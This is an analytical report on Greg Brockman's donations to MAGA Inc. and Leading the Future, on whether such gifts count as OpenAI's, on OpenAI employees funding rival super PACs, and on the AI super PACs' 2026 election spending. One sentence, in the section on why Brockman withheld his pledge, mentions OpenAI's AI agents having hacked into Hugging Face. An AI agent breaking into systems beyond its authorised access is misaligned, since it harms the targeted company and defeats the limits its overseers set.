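Anthropic, which wants stricter rules, spent more on lobbying than OpenAI in each of the first two quarters, $1.6 million to $1 million in the first and $1.97 million to $1.2 million in the second. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, told POGO that “all of the money is on the side of no regulation”, which is a broader claim than these figures support.

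## When an executive's donation counts as personal

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the largest political gifts connected with the company. On one day in September 2025, he and his wife Anna gave $50 million to two super PACs. That is more than three times what OpenAI put into its California committee and, by a rough estimate, federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI says that the Brockmans gave as private citizens. If so, Lehane described the company's policy accurately to staff in February, but he misled them if the gifts were effectively the company's.

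### What the Brockmans gave

Half of the money went to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting President Trump. The super PAC received it on 12 September 2025, according to *OpenAI exec becomes top Trump donor with $25 million gift*, from the news digest Briefly. The husband and wife each gave $12.5 million.

The Brockmans were MAGA Inc.'s largest donors in the second half of 2025. Their $25 million was almost a quarter of the $102 million it raised in those six months, and about 9 per cent of the $289 million it raised in the whole year. The next largest donor was the operator of the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com, which gave $20 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026). The investor Konstantin Sokolov followed with $11 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million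 to Trump's MAGA Inc*.

The other $25 million went to Leading the Future on the same day. The couple had pledged $50 million to the network in total, with the rest due in 2026. But Stan reported that Brockman told staff that autumn that he had no plans to pay the rest.

Neither of them had given on this scale before. Brockman's largest earlier federal donation was $2,700 to Hillary Clinton's campaign in 2016, according to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*. A summary of Brockman's WIRED interview on the website Attack of the Fanboy puts it at $5,400, perhaps by adding two payments together. The couple's 2025 donations came close to those of Jeff Yass, a long-standing Republican donor who gave nearly $54.5 million, and Elon Musk, who gave more than $65 million.

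Leading the Future had very few donors. These are all the contributions in its federal filings from its launch to the end of March 2026:

| Donor | Date | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | 22 August 2025 | $25 million | 33.3% |
| Perplexity, through Perplex AI | 22 August 2025 | $100,000 | 0.1% |
| Greg Brockman | 12 September 2025 | $12.5 million | 16.6% |
| Anna Brockman | 12 September 2025 | $12.5 million | 16.6% |
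| Andreessen Horowitz | 11 February 2026 | $25 million | 33.3% |

By the end of 2025, the Brockmans had provided 49.9 per cent of the super PAC's contributions. Andreessen Horowitz's next gift, which arrived the day before Lehane's memo, reduced the Brockmans' share to a third. Their share was still a third in late 2026 because the super PAC's total had not grown.

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* gives a slightly larger total of $80.8 million for the whole network, which would make the Brockmans' share 31 per cent. But that total seems to count $5 million twice. NOTUS reported that Think Big, the network's Democratic super PAC, received $5.5 million in 2025. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 of that, and the rest came from Leading the Future itself. Without the double counting, the Brockmans' share is again about a third.

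These shares cover only disclosed money. By April 2026, according to Axios, the network had announced raising more than $140 million, about $65 million more than the filings show. Some of the difference may be unpaid pledges, and some may be undisclosed donations to its nonprofit, Build American AI. The Brockmans accounted for 36 per cent of the $140 million if it included their whole pledge, and 18 per cent if it included only what they had paid.

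### Five questions to ask about a gift

Suppose the president of a brewery gives $1 million of her own money to a group that opposes a tax on beer. The brewery's lobbyist helped to plan the group. She tells a reporter that she gave for the future of brewing, the brewery saves a fortune when the tax fails, and the group's director thanks “our friends at the brewery”. Her neighbours might reasonably disagree about whether the gift was personal, because several different things could make it the brewery's:

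1. Whose money was it? The gift is the company's if the company paid or later reimbursed the donor.
2. Who decided to give it? An executive may use her own money but act on the company's instructions.
3. Whose purpose did it serve? She may have wanted to advance her own beliefs, the company's interests or both.
4. Who benefits? The company may gain from the gift even if it had no part in it.
5. How does the recipient see it? A group that thinks the company is paying may treat the company as a donor.

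The questions about money and the decision should count most, because a company can't avoid benefiting from some of what its executives do in private or control how a stranger describes them.

### Whose money it was

On the public evidence, the money was the Brockmans' own. Leading the Future's filing for 2025 lists them as two individual donors. "OpenAI" appears beside Greg Brockman's name only because the form has a field for each individual donor's employer. On 28 May 2026 he rejected claims that OpenAI was funding the super PAC and said he and his wife had paid, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn't Like the Attention Its Co-Founder's Political Donations Are Getting*. No report has suggested that OpenAI reimbursed them.

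A donation can be personal even if the donor earned the money at OpenAI. An engineer there who gives $50 of their salary to a candidate isn't spending company money, and the same reasoning applies to Brockman, whose fortune presumably comes from OpenAI.

Andreessen Horowitz's gifts are much closer to company donations. News reports, including NOTUS's, often describe them as personal gifts from the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The filings show that both payments came from a company, A16Z Capital Management, LLC, and that the super PAC then attributed half of each payment to Andreessen and half to Horowitz. The filing for early 2026 labels this a “partnership attribution”.

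### Who made the decision

There are signs that Brockman acted on his own. The Information, a technology news site, reported that his giving surprised some people close to him because he had taken little part in politics before. Other OpenAI executives gave far less in 2025. According to Gizmodo, Sam Altman gave $7,000 to a fundraising committee for a Democratic senator and $6,600 to Virginia's Democrats, and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, gave $3,500 to a Republican congressman. A company secretly making political donations through its executives would probably have used more than one of them.

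Lehane's role complicates this, because he helped set up the group that received half of the money. The Wall Street Journal reported that he took part in the early conversations, according to Gizmodo. A Wikipedia profile of the network, reproduced in The Washington Times' *Leading the Future*, says he held talks with Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, before the launch. Lapowsky reports in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* that the founders created the super PAC with Lehane's input.

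Transformer adds that people in AI policy circles think Lehane chose Josh Vlasto, one of the two men who run Leading the Future. Neither OpenAI nor the super PAC denied this when asked. That doesn't confirm the story, but it is plausible because Lehane and Vlasto had both worked on the cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake.

Lehane describes a smaller role. He told WIRED in the spring of 2026 that he had advised Brockman about political spending only “in a very general way”. He said he was not involved with Leading the Future and wanted to “let them be their own independent outside thing”. He told WP Intelligence that OpenAI wasn't “so much into the tactics”. OpenAI's spokeswoman gave Transformer much the same account.

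That account may be incomplete. Lapowsky cites a report in The Information that Lehane “provides informal advice” to the super PAC, which sounds as if he kept helping after the launch. Both accounts could be true if he gave advice in the autumn of 2025 and then stopped.

OpenAI could argue that Lehane, like Brockman, acted as a private citizen. OpenAI wrote in its June statement that employees may advise political organisations in their personal capacities. This makes sense for an engineer who helps with a candidate's website at weekends. It makes much less sense for Lehane, who runs OpenAI's politics and advised a group that tries to influence the same laws and politicians. Nobody has shown that OpenAI asked him to advise the group, or how much working time he spent on it, but advice on AI politics from a company's chief lobbyist is hard to treat as personal.

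This makes one of OpenAI's denials hard to accept as written. In May, a spokesperson told WIRED that OpenAI had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had “not provided funding or any other support to them”, according to Obsolete, which quotes the article. The claim about funding is probably true, but the claim about “any other support” is true only if Lehane's advice didn't count as support or as OpenAI's.

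Still, helping to design a super PAC is different from deciding that Brockman should give it $25 million. No document or witness has shown that OpenAI made that decision for him, and even less evidence connects the company with his gift to MAGA Inc.

### What the gifts were for

In a WIRED interview published in February 2026, Brockman presented himself as an apolitical founder and tied the donations to OpenAI's mission of developing advanced AI that benefits humanity, a mission he called “bigger than companies, bigger than corporate structures”. Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE* reports that he also said he was spending more on politics because public opinion was turning against AI. The article cites a September 2025 Pew survey in which 57 per cent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned.

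Brockman had made a similar case on New Year's Eve in an X post about the couple's political giving. He wrote that the United States had to work closely with “builders, researchers, and entrepreneurs” to develop AI responsibly and stay competitive. When NOTUS asked about the donations, an OpenAI spokesperson referred its reporters to this post. The company's press office thus helped explain gifts that the company calls private, though a press office would probably do that for any company president in the news.

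Critics can fairly say that Brockman gave for OpenAI's purposes, because he nearly said so himself. His defenders can answer that supporting OpenAI's mission is different from supporting its business. If a doctor at a cancer hospital gives to a candidate who promises more money for cancer research, she is making a personal donation even though her employer shares her goal.

The comparison is a little too kind to Brockman. He co-founded OpenAI and helped set its mission, and the rules that Leading the Future opposes would affect the company's costs and how fast it could release products. As a founder, he may sincerely see little difference between what is good for the world and what is good for the company.

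The gift to MAGA Inc. is more revealing than the one to Leading the Future because MAGA Inc. isn't an AI group. It supports a president whose policies also cover immigration, taxes and much else. When WIRED asked Brockman about two people federal agents had killed in Minnesota that January, he declined to comment directly and said that AI was “a uniting technology”. Gizmodo, in an article openly hostile to Trump, dismissed his answer as public relations.

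Taken at face value, the answer suggests that Brockman supported Trump for the sake of AI policy and didn't want to defend the rest. That makes the gift look more like a business decision. If he had been a committed Republican for twenty years, it would be easier to believe he would have given the money whatever his job.

### Who benefits

OpenAI stood to gain from both gifts. The Decoder points to the looser regulation the Trump administration had promised, including federal rules in place of state ones. Leading the Future campaigned for the same change. But OpenAI wasn't certain to benefit under Trump. According to Briefly, the administration's attempts to cut green energy could hold back the data centres the company needs.

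Trump's later decisions suited the industry. In December 2025 he signed the order against state AI laws, and on 2 June 2026 he signed another asking AI companies to show the government their most powerful models before release. Gizmodo reports that the final version of the second order cut the government's review period from up to 90 days in an earlier draft to 30, and kept participation voluntary. Politico had reported that David Sacks took the industry's objections to the earlier draft directly to Trump. No reporting connects either order with Brockman's money.

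Saving money under a looser federal law would give OpenAI a motive for the gift, but it is weak evidence that the company was behind it. Google, Meta and Anthropic would also save money, and that doesn't make them donors to MAGA Inc. Brockman presumably benefits too, as a part-owner of OpenAI.

By mid-2026 it was no longer obvious that Leading the Future was helping OpenAI. The company had come to support several state laws that the super PAC's largest backer disliked, and the super PAC's reputation was causing trouble among OpenAI's employees.

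### How the recipients saw it

Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI, probably meant Brockman when he told Transformer that OpenAI was one of his project's four funders. The disclosed donations give that reading some support. Andreessen Horowitz, the Brockmans, Perplexity and Conway gave all but $250,000 of the money that the network's super PACs are known to have received from outsiders. If Leamer was counting these four, he must have meant the Brockmans by "OpenAI", though the match could be a coincidence.

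OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had funded the network. Jesse Hunt, the super PAC's spokesman, added that all decisions about candidates, policy and operations were “made solely by Zac Moffat and Josh Vlasto”.

Hunt's statement is compatible with Leamer's remark that the corporate funders "all have a say" if that means donors give their opinions and the two managers then decide. Most large donors probably have that kind of influence. Whether it amounts to control depends on how often the managers go against a donor's wishes, which outsiders can't see.

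The denials about Build American AI are harder to check. Leading the Future's filings through March 2026 list only $3.5 million in the category where a gift to a nonprofit would normally appear. Yet Transformer describes a $10 million campaign for federal preemption that the super PAC and Build American AI ran in 2025. If they spent close to that amount, much of it must have come from donors who gave directly to the nonprofit. OpenAI says neither it nor the Brockmans were among those donors, and only Leamer's messages contradict this.

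Leamer's belief would matter even if he was wrong about the payments. If the people running a campaign think OpenAI is a funder, they may try not to offend the company, which would then gain influence without spending anything.

Politicians may also connect an executive's donation with the company. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher at OpenAI, welcomed the June statement because the company could now show it to congressional staff. He evidently thought that some of them connected OpenAI with the super PAC. Citation Needed's tracker encourages this connection by grouping donations under related companies, so the Brockmans' $25 million counts towards an AI company's total. If Trump wanted to thank Brockman for his gift with a favour, it would probably also help OpenAI.

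### The state bills in Illinois and New York

Transformer noted that the network's positions on two state bills had moved in the same direction as OpenAI's. One would expect this kind of pattern if OpenAI was steering the network.

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. After employees said they were disappointed, the company dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315, which requires outside audits of AI developers. Build American AI then also endorsed SB 315. Around the same time, Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act, which requires transparency from developers, although it had spent millions opposing the act's sponsor, Alex Bores.

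The change was striking for a group whose leaders had warned at its launch about people who wanted to "erect a patchwork of regulation", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. It also moved the network away from Andreessen Horowitz, which had provided two thirds of the super PAC's money and backs another group, the American Innovators Network, that opposed both bills. That shift is the best argument for Transformer's suspicion, because a group doesn't usually move away from its main donor without a reason.

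But the network gave up very little by making these endorsements. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 only after the legislature had passed it. The RAISE Act was already law when Leading the Future endorsed it, and it was milder than Bores had wanted. New York's governor had rewritten it to resemble California's existing transparency law before signing it in December 2025, and Lehane publicly praised her for aligning the two laws.

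The network did not simply copy OpenAI, either. In its 28 May post supporting the Illinois bill, SB 315, Build American AI criticised the requirement for outside audits, warning that they could become “politicized or ineffective”. That requirement was the main difference between SB 315 and the laws in California and New York, and a group taking orders from OpenAI would probably not have attacked it. The network also kept supporting candidates who opposed strict rules.

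Other explanations are at least as good. Federal legislation had stalled, and Politico describes OpenAI's state campaign as a backup plan for that reason. The network faced the same deadlock and may have drawn the same conclusion. It may also have wanted to look more reasonable to voters worried about AI.

Or the network may have wanted to please Brockman, who hadn't yet paid the second half of his pledge. With $25 million at stake, its managers would have had reason to notice what his company had just endorsed. In that case, the network would have followed OpenAI because of Brockman's money, without anyone at OpenAI directing it.

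A message from OpenAI to Moffatt or Vlasto about the bills would be better evidence that OpenAI directed the network, as would an endorsement that hurt the network and helped only OpenAI. Two low-stakes endorsements within a few weeks, of laws that had already passed, are weak evidence.

### The arguments on each side

The law supports treating Brockman's donations as personal. Executives can give unlimited amounts of their own money to super PACs, and even the ban on contributions by federal contractors makes an exception for the contractors' officers. It also seems fair, because people don't lose their political rights when they are promoted, and most would object if an employer told them which causes they could support. If OpenAI had to answer for every donation by its staff, it would have good reason to start policing those donations.

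The same standard should apply to OpenAI's rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a super PAC in the network that Anthropic funds, and the donation concerned the issue most important to the company. Anyone who counts Brockman's $25 million as OpenAI's should also count Amodei's $1 million as Anthropic's. Brockman gave far more, but the size of a donation alone doesn't make it the company's.

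Critics worry that treating such gifts as purely personal makes it too easy for a company to disown spending that benefits it. Without the company breaking the law or giving anyone an order, its lobbyist can help design a group, its president can fund it, and the group can attack politicians whom the company would rather not attack under its own name. If the attacks work, the company gets the laws it wants, and if they backfire, it can say that it gave nothing and disliked the tactics.

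Sacha Haworth, director of the Tech Oversight Project, argued that OpenAI and Leading the Future were “two sides of the same coin” because OpenAI's political strategist had thought up Leading the Future and OpenAI's president had paid for it and launched it. Campaign Legal Center goes further and treats the whole industry as a single “incredibly small group of corporations, executives, and investors” buying influence. That makes some sense from a voter's point of view, because the advertisement is the same whoever paid for it.

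But treating OpenAI, the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz as one donor makes it impossible to say who is responsible for what, which matters for judging what OpenAI said. Haworth claimed in the same press release that OpenAI also opposed the strongest AI safety laws, but within weeks that was hard to reconcile with OpenAI's support for SB 315. Andreessen Horowitz gave twice as much as the Brockmans and wanted something different from OpenAI.

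The critics are right about Lehane, however. If OpenAI wanted people to regard Brockman's gift as private, it should have kept Lehane, its chief lobbyist, away from the group that received it, or at least disclosed his role when it addressed questions about the group in June. It is wrong to call Leading the Future "OpenAI-funded", but OpenAI can't fairly call it wholly separate either, because one senior OpenAI executive helped plan the super PAC and another paid for a third of it.

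## How OpenAI's employees used their freedom to give

Lehane's February 2026 memo left OpenAI's employees free to support any candidates they liked. Greg Brockman had already used that freedom when he and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future. Some of his staff disliked the group and argued about it with him and Lehane, and a few donated to the other side.

### From the memo to Brockman's message

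In February, Leading the Future told the New York Times that it expected the Brockmans' second $25 million in the first quarter of the year, according to Stan. The quarter ended on 31 March without the payment.

That spring, employees raised concerns with Lehane's global affairs team. One employee told Transformer that staff objected to the company's links with the super PAC and to some of OpenAI's own policy positions. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed Lehane to clarify the relationship. Brockman said in an interview the same month that he did not agree with all of the super PAC's spending decisions.

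Lovely reported that on 1 June Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed the company's statement on political giving for employees. Some employees were pleased. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), said he was happy OpenAI had published it. He added that “personally I really dislike a lot of things I’ve heard about LTF”, meaning Leading the Future.

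The argument continued after the statement. Lovely obtained messages from OpenAI's workplace chat on Slack, and the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm summarised his article in Arabic. According to the newspaper, engineers and researchers were furious about Brockman's support for the super PAC. They warned managers that it was damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to competitors such as Anthropic, which they saw as stricter about safety. It is unclear how many employees complained.

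Brockman answered on Slack on 11 June, ten days after the statement. He wrote, “I feel terrible about the fact that LTF keeps reflecting on the company”, and called the group a distraction for people at OpenAI. He said he had been thinking hard about “how to turn the ship on it”. He wrote that he and his wife had given $25 million so far and had “no plans to donate more at this time”.

The last three words are about as open-ended as "anytime soon", CNN's paraphrase of Lehane in February. In the lines the Times quoted, Brockman regretted what the super PAC was doing to OpenAI, but he didn't criticise its aims or take back his first gift.

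### How the news came out

Brockman never announced the change publicly. By mid-July, federal filings showed that the second payment hadn't arrived in the first half of the year, but not why. The Times reported his message on 30 September, more than three months after he wrote it, and Lovely's article for Semafor followed on 2 October with more of the Slack exchanges. Leading the Future and a representative for the Brockmans declined to comment to the Times.

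The delay misled outsiders about the summer's donations. OpenAI's president, Brockman, had already told his staff that he didn't plan to give again. A month later, on 15 July, the technology magazine WIRED reported that OpenAI employees were funding a super PAC opposed to his, and it looked as if the two sides were spending more and more against each other.

### Why Brockman held back the money

The headline on Lovely's article says that employees “forced” Brockman to back down. The Guardrails Alliance, the rival super PAC that some of them gave to, credited pressure from inside and outside the company. Brockman's message partly supports this explanation, since he apologised to his staff for the distraction and told them about the money in the same post.

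Both sources had reasons to favour that explanation, however. Campaign groups like to take credit for victories. In September, before he published the Slack messages, Lovely had already argued in his newsletter, Obsolete, that AI researchers have “substantial leverage over their employers” because they are scarce, though he may well be right.

The dates are a bigger difficulty, because the payment was already late at the end of March, well before the May meeting. Either staff had been complaining to Brockman earlier, which is quite possible, or something else was also holding him back. He may simply have been slow to pay.

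Brockman may also have had doubts about how the group was spending his money. The most likely cause is its campaign against Alex Bores, the network's best-known fight, in which some OpenAI employees were backing Bores. If by "turn the ship" Brockman meant that he wanted the super PAC to change course, withholding $25 million would have been an effective way to press for it.

Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, places more emphasis on the backlash outside the company. She notes that voters had turned against AI and data centres, and about a hundred Democratic campaign workers had signed a letter urging their party to refuse the super PAC's money. But the public alarm over OpenAI's AI agents, which had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, didn't begin until July, and the campaign workers wrote their letter in September. Neither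 can explain a message from June, though both would have given Brockman reasons not to change his mind afterwards.

Staff pressure best explains why Brockman wrote to employees when he did. It explains the missed payment in March less well, and his own unease probably contributed to both.

### What employees gave

The Guardrails Alliance launched in June 2026, about a week after Brockman's message. *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a $5 million super PAC of technology workers and trade unions, formed to counter the industry's much larger spending. The $5 million presumably included pledges, because the group reported receiving only $741,777.63 by 30 June. It hoped to raise $15 million for the 2026 elections.

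Press reports give different figures for what OpenAI's employees contributed, mainly because they counted different things. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026), an article in the business magazine Inc., reports counts by WIRED and Transformer. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026), published on 19 August, gives Mission Local's own count.

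| Recipient | Amount | OpenAI donors | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails Alliance | More than $215,000 | 7 | WIRED, July |
| Guardrails Alliance | $205,000 | 2 | Mission Local, August |
| Dream NYC, a super PAC supporting Bores | $200,000 | 1 | Mission Local, August |
| Bores's campaign | $86,000 | 16 | Mission Local, August |
| Scott Wiener's campaign | $93,000 | 17 | Mission Local, August |
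| The campaigns of Bores, Wiener and Manny Rutinel | About $220,000 | Not given | Transformer, July |

The two figures for the Guardrails Alliance are consistent. Mission Local used federal filings covering the period to 30 June, which listed two OpenAI donors. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, had given $200,000, and Gabriel Wu, a researcher, had given $5,000. The super PAC told WIRED about two more gifts of $5,000 each, from Wolfe and another alignment researcher, Julie Steele, which bring the total to $215,000. It added that at least three other current employees would appear in later filings, which explains the “more than” and brings the number of donors to seven.

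Wolfe had publicly welcomed OpenAI's statement in June. He evidently didn't think it settled the matter, or he wanted stricter AI rules regardless of what Brockman did.

The figures for direct gifts to candidates are harder to reconcile. Mission Local's totals for Bores and Wiener come to $179,000, about $41,000 less than Transformer's total for three candidates. Gifts to Rutinel, another congressional candidate, probably account for much of the gap. The donor counts also cannot be added together, because some people gave to more than one campaign.

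Wiener was running for Congress in San Francisco. As a state senator, he had written SB 1047, an AI regulation bill that OpenAI's leaders publicly opposed. Employees who gave to him were therefore backing a politician who had clashed with both the company and its president's super PAC.

Cerón Uribe gave $428,000, about two thirds of the roughly $635,000 that OpenAI's employees are known to have given to the two super PACs and three candidates. He gave $200,000 to each super PAC, which together made up 96 per cent of the employees' super PAC donations, and a total of $28,000 to the candidates. He told WIRED that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold private companies accountable. He said giving was an “easy” decision because the Guardrails Alliance was resisting billionaires, including Brockman, who wanted to keep AI unregulated. Leading the Future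 rejects that description and says it supports federal rules.

The Guardrails Alliance is so small that a few gifts from Cerón Uribe and Wu made up more than a quarter of what it had reported raising by the end of June. Leading the Future's main super PAC had raised $75.8 million by then, about a hundred times as much.

These figures cover a few dozen donors at most, and people who care strongly about AI safety are more likely to give to candidates who campaign on it, so the figures don't show that OpenAI's staff as a whole had turned against Brockman. But Mission Local found no employee whose giving came close to Brockman's, and the largest donors among the staff backed the side he opposed.

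### How Anthropic's employees compare

Anthropic's employees gave more than OpenAI's, and they supported the same side as their chief executive, Dario Amodei. The table uses Mission Local's figures, except that the amount OpenAI's staff gave to super PACs also includes the gifts reported by WIRED.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Top executive's gifts to AI super PACs | $25 million, from Brockman and his wife | $1 million, from Amodei |
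| Other employees' gifts to AI super PACs | About $415,000 | About $3 million |
| Employees' gifts to Bores | $86,000 from 16 people | $254,000 from 45 people |
| Employees' gifts to Wiener | $93,000 from 17 people | About $200,000 from 34 people |

The $3 million from Anthropic's employees also came from very few people, and five employees' gifts to Public First made up most of it. Daniel Ziegler, a machine learning researcher, gave $790,000 to Dream NYC, nearly four times as much as Cerón Uribe. Dream NYC spent about $2.48 million on Bores, so employees of the two rival companies may have paid for as much as 40 per cent of that spending.

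The pattern was similar at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Its employees gave at least $320,000 to federal races, including $250,000 that the software engineer Kate Woolverton gave to Public First.

Direct gifts to candidates, by contrast, averaged about $5,400 to $5,900 at both companies and for both candidates. Federal law caps what each person may give to a candidate, so a wealthy donor can't give much more than a well-paid colleague. Nearly all of the inequality in the table comes from gifts to super PACs, which are uncapped.

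Anthropic's employees gave the AI super PACs three times as much as their chief executive, Dario Amodei, did, while the Brockmans gave sixty times as much as OpenAI's staff. Anthropic's rules weren't necessarily fairer, since Amodei could presumably have given more than $1 million. And because the Anthropic employees who gave mostly agreed with him, their donations don't show whether employees would feel free to oppose him.

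In one respect, an employee who disagreed with the company's politics was better off at OpenAI. Anthropic's $40 million couldn't pay for election work, but an employee there who wanted lighter rules still worked for a company that funded arguments against them. OpenAI employees had to compete with their president's money but, as far as anyone knows, not with the company's.

### Did everyone have the same freedom?

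OpenAI's policy lets any employee give, and the company wrote in June that those who do “speak for themselves and not OpenAI”. Critics can reply that a policy that treats everyone alike may still have very unequal effects.

A co-founder of OpenAI is likely to be far richer than an engineer who joined last year, and so able to give far more to a super PAC. It would take 5,000 gifts the size of Wolfe's to match what the Brockmans gave to Leading the Future, or 2,500 to match Greg Brockman's half. Most of OpenAI's executives didn't give this much. Sam Altman gave $1 million to Donald Trump's inauguration fund after the 2024 election, as Gizmodo notes, but many engineers could have matched his largest campaign gifts in 2025.

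A company president's gift also carries the authority of the job. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that people there routinely hear congressional offices say “OpenAI wants” when describing what Leading the Future wants, because OpenAI's executives fund it. Congressional staff are much less likely to attribute the Guardrails Alliance's demands to OpenAI, even though seven of the company's employees gave to it.

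Suppose a water company lets all its employees speak at a council hearing on water prices. A meter reader says the proposed increase is too high, and the chief executive says it is necessary. Both say they are speaking for themselves. The councillors will believe that the meter reader is, but they will probably assume that the chief executive is giving the company's view.

Theodore Schleifer, one of the reporters who broke the story for the Times, argued that this ambiguity lets companies disown an executive's gift when it is embarrassing and claim it when that is convenient. OpenAI hasn't openly claimed Brockman's gift, but if Kasten is right, it didn't need to, because congressional offices were already linking the gift to the company.

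Defenders of the policy can answer that all political giving is unequal in this way. The owner of a supermarket chain can give more than a cashier, and nobody blames the chain's rules on political donations. An employer that wanted to make its employees' giving more equal would have to limit what they do with their own money. If OpenAI had capped each employee's gifts at $100,000, it would have stopped Cerón Uribe as well as Brockman from giving as much as they did, and it could hardly have limited what Brockman's wife gave.

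This is a good argument against a cap for everyone, but OpenAI could have had a separate rule for its top executives. Bruce Freed, who runs the Center for Political Accountability, a nonprofit that wants companies to be more open about political spending, told Fearn that top executives' contributions “can pose a serious risk to a company”. He thinks boards should consider the reputational consequences when an executive's politics overlaps with the business. OpenAI could, for instance, require its most senior executives to consult the board before making large gifts to groups that campaign on AI. The rule would exempt engineers and cover only the few people whose gifts others are likely to mistake for the company's.

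The other defence is that OpenAI's employees opposed their president openly and kept their jobs. They gave under their own names to a super PAC created partly to counter his, and Cerón Uribe explained his reasons to a national magazine. Sneha Revanur, founder of the AI policy group Encode, saw the donations as a sign that employees felt able to “criticize and even flatly oppose the actions of their leaders”, and as a warning that the people who know the technology best are worried about it.

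Employees may also have had more effect by arguing on Slack than by donating. They gave about $415,000 to the two super PACs opposing Brockman's side, while Leading the Future did not receive the $25 million it had expected from him. If their complaints were even a small part of the reason, the argument cost it more than they could have hoped to match with donations. Leading the Future could manage without the money because it had $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz, but it had lost the support of one of its founding donors, at least for the time being.

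Few workers have this kind of influence over an employer. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told Mission Local that employees of the leading AI companies “have talent that’s hard to replace”. She described the donors as a subset of workers with strong opinions, money to give and, presumably, job security. An office assistant at OpenAI has the same right to donate and complain on Slack, but the company would have much less reason to worry about losing her to Anthropic.

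Even the researchers may be less secure than they seemed that summer. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company said that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information and that it hadn't fired them for speaking out. The three dispute this, and nothing suggests that the firings were related to political donations. Their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says that staff could “raise safety concerns and disagree openly” until the way the company handled the firings made their former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter supports the claim that employees could oppose Brockman freely in June, but it also suggests that some might be more careful in the next campaign.

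## What the super PACs achieved in the 2026 elections

OpenAI probably gave up very little influence over the November 2026 elections by keeping its money out of super PACs. According to *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank, about as much as Anthropic gave Public First Action in February. A similar donation from OpenAI to Leading the Future would most likely have gone unspent.

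### How much the networks spent

In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) analysed federal filings for the news site The Intercept in late October. Sledge found that Leading the Future and Public First had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, in which each party's voters choose its candidates. They spent $21.3 million of that, or 42 per cent, supporting or opposing Alex Bores in one New York House race.

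The networks spent far less on the general election. Only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending (money for or against particular candidates) had gone to contested general election races. Bot Mutiny, summarising The Intercept's analysis, reports that Leading the Future spent $7.4 million on the general election up to 26 October and Public First spent $1.1 million. If the 5 per cent refers to these two networks' combined spending, it comes to about $3 million. Most of that supported one Republican senator, Darline Graham of South Carolina.

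Later counts are higher. Stan cites a WIRED estimate that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, and a tally by Citation Needed's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, that all AI super PACs together spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told The Intercept that the companies had “underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout”. A Public First spokesperson said that Leading the Future's “biggest backers are walking away”, presumably referring to Brockman, who had held back his second $25 million. But the network reported $34 million on hand shortly before the election, so a shortage of money can't have been the main reason for its results.

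Safe seats are one explanation for part of the drop. Many congressional districts lean so heavily towards one party that the primary effectively decides who wins, so a group that wants to influence the choice has to spend there. The 5 per cent figure shows that the networks put little money into the races that decided which party would control Congress, but it doesn't prove that they became timid.

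### The Bores race

Leading the Future made Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, its main target when he ran for Congress in the state's 12th district, in Manhattan. According to Stan, by the June primary Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First about $15 million for him. Together, that is roughly $23 million, almost $2 million more than The Intercept's total. Both articles appeared long after the race, so late spending can't explain the gap, but the two counts may treat allied groups differently.

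Leading the Future attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with contracts from ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Bores replied that he had quit over those contracts. Transformer wrote in March that weaknesses were beginning to appear in his account. Bloomberg had reported that he cited burnout and travel when he left, and Politico had reported that he owned Palantir stock until January 2026, three months into his campaign. He made between $1,000 and $2,500 from selling it, and the proceeds went to immigrant rights groups.

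This line of attack had nothing to do with AI regulation, and it was an odd one for a network whose backers included Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir. The network presumably chose it because Democratic primary voters dislike ICE.

Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. He had $8.1 million in AI money against him but almost twice as much behind him, so the difference in spending does not explain his defeat.

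A single election result can't show what effect the attacks had, because it doesn't show how Bores would have fared without them. He might have lost anyway to a stronger candidate. The attacks might have lost him votes that Public First's advertising then won back, or they might have made a little-known legislator famous. Bores himself thought the money had drawn more attention to AI as a political issue, as he told The Intercept. Polls taken before and after each wave of advertising would help to separate these possibilities.

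Leading the Future's gain was also limited. The network kept one critic out of Congress but did not get an ally in his place, because Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too.

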